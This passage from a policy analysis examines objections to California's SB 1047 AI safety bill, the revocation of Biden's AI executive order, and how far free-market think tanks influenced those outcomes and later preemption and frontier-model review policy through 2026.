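The amendments weakened the objection about open models less than most, because the final bill still required developers to test for the risks of later modifications. A company can watch for misuse and cut off users when it runs a model on its own servers, but not once it has published the weights. Whether the bill would have phased out open models depends on how dangerous they became. It would have stopped the release of an open model only if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and preventing such releases was the bill's purpose.

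### Speculative harms

In April, Ball called the bill's scenarios "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". The August signatories called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. They also cited a study concluding that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot acquire new skills on their own.

The study was mostly irrelevant, because a model does not need to teach itself anything to help a person make a weapon. The lack of past disasters was also weak evidence about models larger than any then known to exist. Wiener told Lofgren that OpenAI and Anthropic had identified help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a potential risk of their own models. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon. These were forecasts,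 and the critics were right that the harm had not happened, but a safety test before release is only useful if it comes before the harm.

Wiener also said that "Terminator" risks were not the bill's focus. But in its analysis, the committee recommended the bill as a framework for overseeing AI given the risk of a loss of control that might end in human extinction, so Ball had not invented that motive.

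### One state and the whole country

The June signatories warned that California would become an "unfortunate outlier" from the approach that a bipartisan group of US senators had proposed. They also predicted that the cost of compliance would drive companies out of the state and reduce its tax revenue.

Wiener answered that Congress had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks, apart from the one banning TikTok, and that California had acted before, for example on data privacy. On costs, he argued that the largest developers had already promised the White House to do this kind of testing. They also could not avoid the bill by leaving California, since it applied to any developer doing business in the state.

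That last reply rebuts the prediction that companies would leave, but it strengthens the complaint about national policy. If every large developer that sells in the state must comply, California's legislature is in effect setting rules for the country. Thierer and Chilson had also opposed the federal reporting rules in Biden's order, partly because they thought such decisions belonged to Congress. Their two positions are consistent, but if both had prevailed while Congress did nothing, developers would have had no binding federal or state duties of this kind.

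### The "average market price" problem

The veto letter's most technical objection was to the $100 million cost threshold. The bill based a model's cost on "average market prices of cloud compute". The letter argued that no one could determine that average, because large customers negotiate their own prices and discounts, and that developers would be "subject to regulatory whim".

Suppose a developer trains a model just above 10^26 operations on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The run takes

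10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours.

Training the model costs about $97 million at $1.40 per chip-hour, so the bill does not apply, but about $104 million at $1.50, so the bill applies in full. The dividing line is $1.44, so a disagreement of a few cents could decide whether the developer needs a safety protocol and annual audits. The June signatories were also right that a competitor could train an identical model later and have no duties under the bill. In this example, that would happen if prices fell by 7 percent, from $1.50 to $1.40.

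The problem disappears when prices are well above the level at which the run reaches the cost threshold. At $2.50, the same run costs about $174 million, and an estimate would have to be more than 40 percent too low to put it under the threshold. Every run above 10^26 operations would then exceed the cost threshold too, so only the count of operations would matter. When prices are well below that level, a run of this size is clearly exempt, and only some larger runs are in doubt. For example, if the developer did not know whether the average price was $1.00 or $1.10, only runs between about 1.31 × 10^26 and 1.44 × 10^26 operations would be uncertain.

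Efficiency could matter more than price. If each chip performed only 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the run would cost about $130 million even at $1.40.

The uncertainty was real, but it affected a narrow band of models, and a developer near the line could comply to be safe or train a slightly smaller model. "Regulatory whim" is also an exaggeration. The bill used the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so the company made the first estimate. The Government Operations Agency also could not have extended the bill to cheaper models, because it had no power to change the $100 million threshold.

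### The groups and SB 53

In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that Wiener also wrote. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes that critics attacked SB 1047 for its new liability, its shutdown requirement and its rules on cloud customers. SB 53 contains no comparable shutdown or cloud-customer rules and no general duty of reasonable care. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but sets no standard for how well they must do it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Legislators also dropped a plan for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

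A group's reaction to SB 53 therefore helps show whether it had objected only to SB 1047's design or opposed any state regulation of AI developers. If it had objected only to the design, it should have minded SB 53 much less.

R Street's reaction is mixed. *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, an R Street Institute column published after the signing, argues that government should regulate AI "as little as possible" and favors a federal approach. It opens with a ChatGPT summary, which the writer endorses, warning that SB 53's reports could expose trade secrets and impose heavy compliance burdens. But the column also calls most of California's new AI laws "manageable for the industry", a far less alarmed view than the veto letter's.

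There is less evidence about the other groups. In a June paper on state and local AI rules, the Cato Institute (2025) urged lawmakers to review their existing powers before adding new ones. That suggests a general reluctance about state regulation, but the paper predates the final form of SB 53. The committee's summary lists two outright opponents of SB 53, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Both had signed the veto letter with R Street and TechFreedom, and both still objected after most of the provisions they had attacked were gone. TechFreedom, the Abundance Institute, Mercatus and Americans for Prosperity do not appear in the summary. They may have accepted the law, or they may only have not registered a position.

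## How much the groups influenced the outcomes

The groups got both of the outcomes they wanted. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and Trump revoked the executive order less than four months later. But richer and better-connected people wanted the same things. Evidence that the groups made a difference could take four forms:

- access to the person who made the decision;
- that person's use of the groups' arguments, especially unusual ones that the groups made first;
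- a statement by that person of having relied on them;
- a good reason to think the decision would have gone the other way without them.

The most important question is what would probably have happened without the groups, because a group can have access to policymakers and hear its arguments repeated without changing the outcome. It is also the hardest question to answer.

### The revocation of the executive order

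The groups objected early. Chilson sorted the order into good, bad and ugly parts in a post on 30 October 2023, when only a press release was available. Americans for Prosperity later reproduced the post. Two weeks after Chilson wrote it, AFP Foundation asked for records on the relevant section of the Defense Production Act.

By late January 2024, Republican senators were making similar complaints. Chatterjee and Bordelon reported that staff for Ted Cruz of Texas, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, were exploring changes to the DPA to hobble the order. John Thune of South Dakota was working with Cruz to curb the DPA's use for AI testing rules. AFP wanted to go further, and its analyst Thomas Kimbrell said the group was pressing Congress to let the DPA lapse unless lawmakers agreed to "significant reform".

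State officials joined the opposition in February, when Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes led 20 states in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. The states argued that the Defense Production Act lets the president order the production of materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a technology. Thierer had made much the same argument to Politico in January, and he cited the states' letter before Congress in March.

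This sequence is the best evidence that the groups influenced the opposition to the order, but it does not show that anyone copied them. Others could easily have reached the argument on their own, since, as Thierer said of production, the act "has it in the title". Technology lobbyists had objected soon after Biden issued the order. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who was drafting AI legislation with the Democratic majority leader, told Politico that there was no national emergency on AI. AFP Foundation used nearly the same line when it announced its lawsuit, but that was on the same day. Reyes's announcement does not mention any of the groups.

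The DPA argument is also missing from the reasons Trump and the Republican platform gave for opposing the order. At a rally in Iowa on 2 December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order on his first day back in office and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. By then, AFP Foundation had requested records but had not yet sued, and the attorneys general had not written their letter. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a new order calling for AI free from ideological bias.

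The attorneys general had also raised censorship, warning that the government could use its control over AI for "censoring responses in the name of combatting 'disinformation'", according to Fox News. This warning is much closer to Trump's position than the argument about production is, but Trump had taken that position before they raised it.

The Koch network also had poor access to Trump. AFP Action, AFP's election-spending arm, endorsed Nikki Haley for the Republican nomination in November 2023 and kept spending on her campaign until after the South Carolina primary in February 2024. On 15 January 2025, five days before revoking the order, Trump asked people on social media not to recommend anyone who had worked for "Americans for No Prosperity". AFP's spending on congressional races could not make up for this, because revoking an executive order takes only the president's signature.

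Technology investors were better placed than the groups to influence the White House. Ben Horowitz, cofounder of Andreessen Horowitz, promised in late 2023 to fund candidates who shared his opposition to AI regulation and to oppose those who did not. Horowitz and his partner Marc Andreessen backed Trump in July 2024, and Trump later made another venture capitalist, David Sacks, his AI adviser. But Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order seven months before that endorsement, and he revoked it on the same day as dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. He would almost certainly have revoked it without the groups' influence, and probably without the investors' too.

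The groups' legal work might have mattered more if Trump had lost. Chatterjee and Bordelon described a Supreme Court case, brought by another group with Koch ties, that threatened the rule telling courts to defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws. One policy analyst told them the effect on Biden's order was "potentially huge". The court ended that rule in June 2024. With 20 states already objecting and senators looking for ways to amend the DPA, Section 4.2 could have faced a serious challenge under another Democratic president.

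BIS had not finalized its reporting rule when Trump revoked the order, and it never did. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal. The revocation removed the instruction behind the rule but left Section 705 in place, so a later president could order a similar rule. AFP Foundation had asked BIS to drop the rule, and in practice BIS did, but the change of president is enough to explain that.

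### Newsom's veto

Newsom explained his decision in a message to the State Senate. The message overlaps with the two coalition letters that some of the groups signed, but less than one might expect if the letters had persuaded him.

| Issue | The coalition letters | Newsom's veto message |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Nobody can determine the average price of computing, and identical models may face different rules | Smaller, specialized models may be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covers |
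| What to regulate | Misuse, not the development of models | Risk in context, such as use in high-risk settings or for critical decisions |
| Lack of past disasters | The harms are "entirely theoretical" | Rules need evidence, but California cannot wait for a major catastrophe |
| State or federal law | California would become an outlier | A California-only approach may be warranted, especially if Congress does not act |
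| Innovation | Compliance costs would drive companies away | The bill could hold back beneficial innovation |

Newsom clearly agreed with the signatories about innovation and partly agreed that the use of a model matters, but he contradicted them on the role of the states. The signatories thought the bill would burden too many developers. Newsom's main criticism was about model size: he worried that the bill would miss dangerous models and give the public a false sense of security. His objection implies that the bill should have covered more models.

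Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he left out of his message, since a veto message is also a political document. The opponents with the most obvious access to him were in California. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed the bill, and eight of the state's Democrats in Congress asked him to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized it in Fortune.

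When Newsom announced the veto, he named Li among the experts who would help California develop its own safeguards. This is the closest he came to saying whose advice he relied on, and he named an academic rather than a think tank. Industry was divided, and Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom also did not fully accept the other companies' arguments. OpenAI had argued that the federal government should handle the national security risks of AI, but Newsom insisted in his message that California had a role there.

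The evidence for the groups' influence is indirect. R Street and TechFreedom signed the veto letter alongside business groups that a California governor has good reason to listen to. Dean Ball had criticized the bill sharply in his newsletter in February, within days of its introduction and well before most members of Congress spoke up. Investors or their lobbyists may have picked up his arguments. But none of this shows that Newsom got the arguments from the groups, and he had heard similar ones from people whose support he needed more.

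Nobody can calculate the groups' share of spending against SB 1047 from California's lobbying reports, because organizations that employ lobbyists must report their total spending and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill. AFP, which had the most money of the groups, does not appear to have campaigned against the bill. Newsom would probably have vetoed it even if none of the groups had opposed it.

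### Advice and jobs under Trump

Americans for Prosperity (AFP) kept trying to influence federal policy after the revocation. It sent the White House advice on AI in March 2025, when the administration was collecting public comments for its AI Action Plan. More than 10,000 people and organizations responded, so sending advice was no sign of special access. In *AFP Applauds White House Directive on AI* (2025), AFP praised the administration for correcting "Biden-era efforts to centrally control AI development" and asked Congress to write the change into law. This agreement is not strong evidence of influence either, because Trump had been promising that correction since 2023.

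Dean Ball is the clearest case of someone from these groups shaping federal AI policy, though his White House work came after both of the decisions in question. He went from Mercatus to the White House science office in April 2025, helped write the action plan published that July, and left in August. Ball has also supported some oversight. The plan called for the government to evaluate frontier models (the most advanced ones) for national security risks. In 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, Ball and Kevin Frazier proposed that companies voluntarily share models with important new capabilities with the Commerce Department a few weeks before release.

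### The DPA's information power

In 2024, Kimbrell demanded that Congress reform the DPA or let it expire. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, one of at least two lapses in 40 years, according to the Congressional Research Service. But this happened during a government shutdown, and Congress soon restored the act. The Congressional Research Service was at least aware of R Street's arguments, since its brief on renewal (2025) linked to an R Street commentary against the act.

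The bill to renew the act, H.R. 7688, would keep the power behind Section 4.2 and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. Even the higher fine would be 0.1 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. The bill would stop the president from using this power to obtain sensitive personal information, but reports on models and computing clusters contain little of that. It would also create a subcommittee to study how AI and other new technologies affect national defense.

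The bill's changes to Title I, the power to put government orders first, more closely match AFP Foundation's complaint about emergencies. Under the bill, the president could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That limit might have complicated the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic, but it would not have affected Biden's reporting requirements. If the groups influenced the bill, they helped limit a power that Biden had not used for AI.

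H.R. 7688 had no Senate companion as of August 2026. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, tried to attach the whole bill to the annual defense bill through his *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026).

The Defense Production Act (DPA) does not seem to have lapsed again after 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes new money for a gas pipeline in October, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) covers a plan to increase fuel production. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because money already in the DPA's fund could outlast some of the act's powers. Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026) reports that Congress had also passed a stopgap law that funded the government into December and extended some cybersecurity powers,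 but it is unclear whether that law extended the DPA too.

### Preemption of state laws

The veto of SB 1047 stopped only that bill, and California passed SB 53 a year later. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, could stop many bills, so the groups have put more effort into it, though Congress has so far not enacted it.

In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block state AI laws, according to The Star's *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress* (2025). Attorneys general from both parties had campaigned against the proposal, so state officials could obstruct the groups as well as help them against Biden. Trump then asked Congress to put a similar provision in the defense bill. When that failed, he ordered federal agencies on 11 December to act against state laws, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt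 to Preempt State AI Laws*. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026).

The next month, Americans for Prosperity led a letter to Congress, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Its 43 signatories, including Chilson and Thierer, asked for temporary preemption while Congress wrote a national framework. Like the opponents of SB 1047 in 2024, they warned that a few states could end up setting national standards.

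On 24 March, AFP, the Abundance Institute and others signed a second letter, posted by Independent Women (2026), a conservative women's group. They urged Congress to adopt the White House's new legislative framework but accepted that states should enforce their laws on fraud, consumers and children. Trump had been pushing for preemption before either letter, so the groups were supporting his policy more than setting it.

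In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws on AI model development, probably including SB 53, for three years. The preemption would then end unless Congress renewed it, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. AFP had requested something similar in January, but a time limit is also an obvious compromise after a 99 to 1 defeat, so the drafters may have chosen it independently.

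Congress had not preempted state AI laws by early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victories, though a federal standard could follow. If Democrats write that standard, it may include duties the groups dislike.

### Federal review of frontier models since June 2026

The revocation ended compulsory reporting under Biden's order, but it did not keep the government out of AI development for long. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, which was strikingly good at finding software vulnerabilities, the White House prepared an order on reviewing advanced models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but backed out. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he did so after calls from Sacks and other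 technology leaders. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) also credits the industry. A source told Lawfare that Trump backed out because he "just hates regulation".

Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release (an earlier draft had 90) and rules out mandatory licensing. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). Trump's order does have a similar purpose to Biden's, but it only invites cooperation, whereas Biden's required reports.

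Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to two models. The order relied on export controls, not the DPA, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Protect Democracy says in its lawsuit that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that public access stopped worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

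The legal basis is no firmer than that of Biden's order, and arguably weaker. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the export rules apply, because BIS has said that potential access to controlled technology does not by itself count as releasing it. Protect Democracy says the government has not named any statute that authorizes the voluntary framework. Section 4.2 of Biden's order cited a statute and published its thresholds. The new order calls for a classified process to decide which models qualify, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework itself was still unpublished.

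The groups have also criticized parts of Trump's review. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called the June order "a step in the right direction" but told O'Brien that giving so much discretion to the director of the National Security Agency set a "dangerous precedent". He worried that the government could use the policy against companies it was fighting with, and gave Anthropic as an example. Commerce issued its directive ten days later.

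On 9 September, AFP and R Street signed a letter to Trump with Public Citizen, the Center for American Progress and other groups that rarely side with them on regulation. In the letter, posted by the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), the groups asked Trump to publish the framework and warned that keeping it secret favors the largest companies. They did not ask him to end the reviews. In 2024, AFP Foundation had asked BIS to withdraw its reporting rule. AFP's request to Trump was therefore milder, even though the reviews could keep a model from the public, which Biden's reporting requirement could not do.
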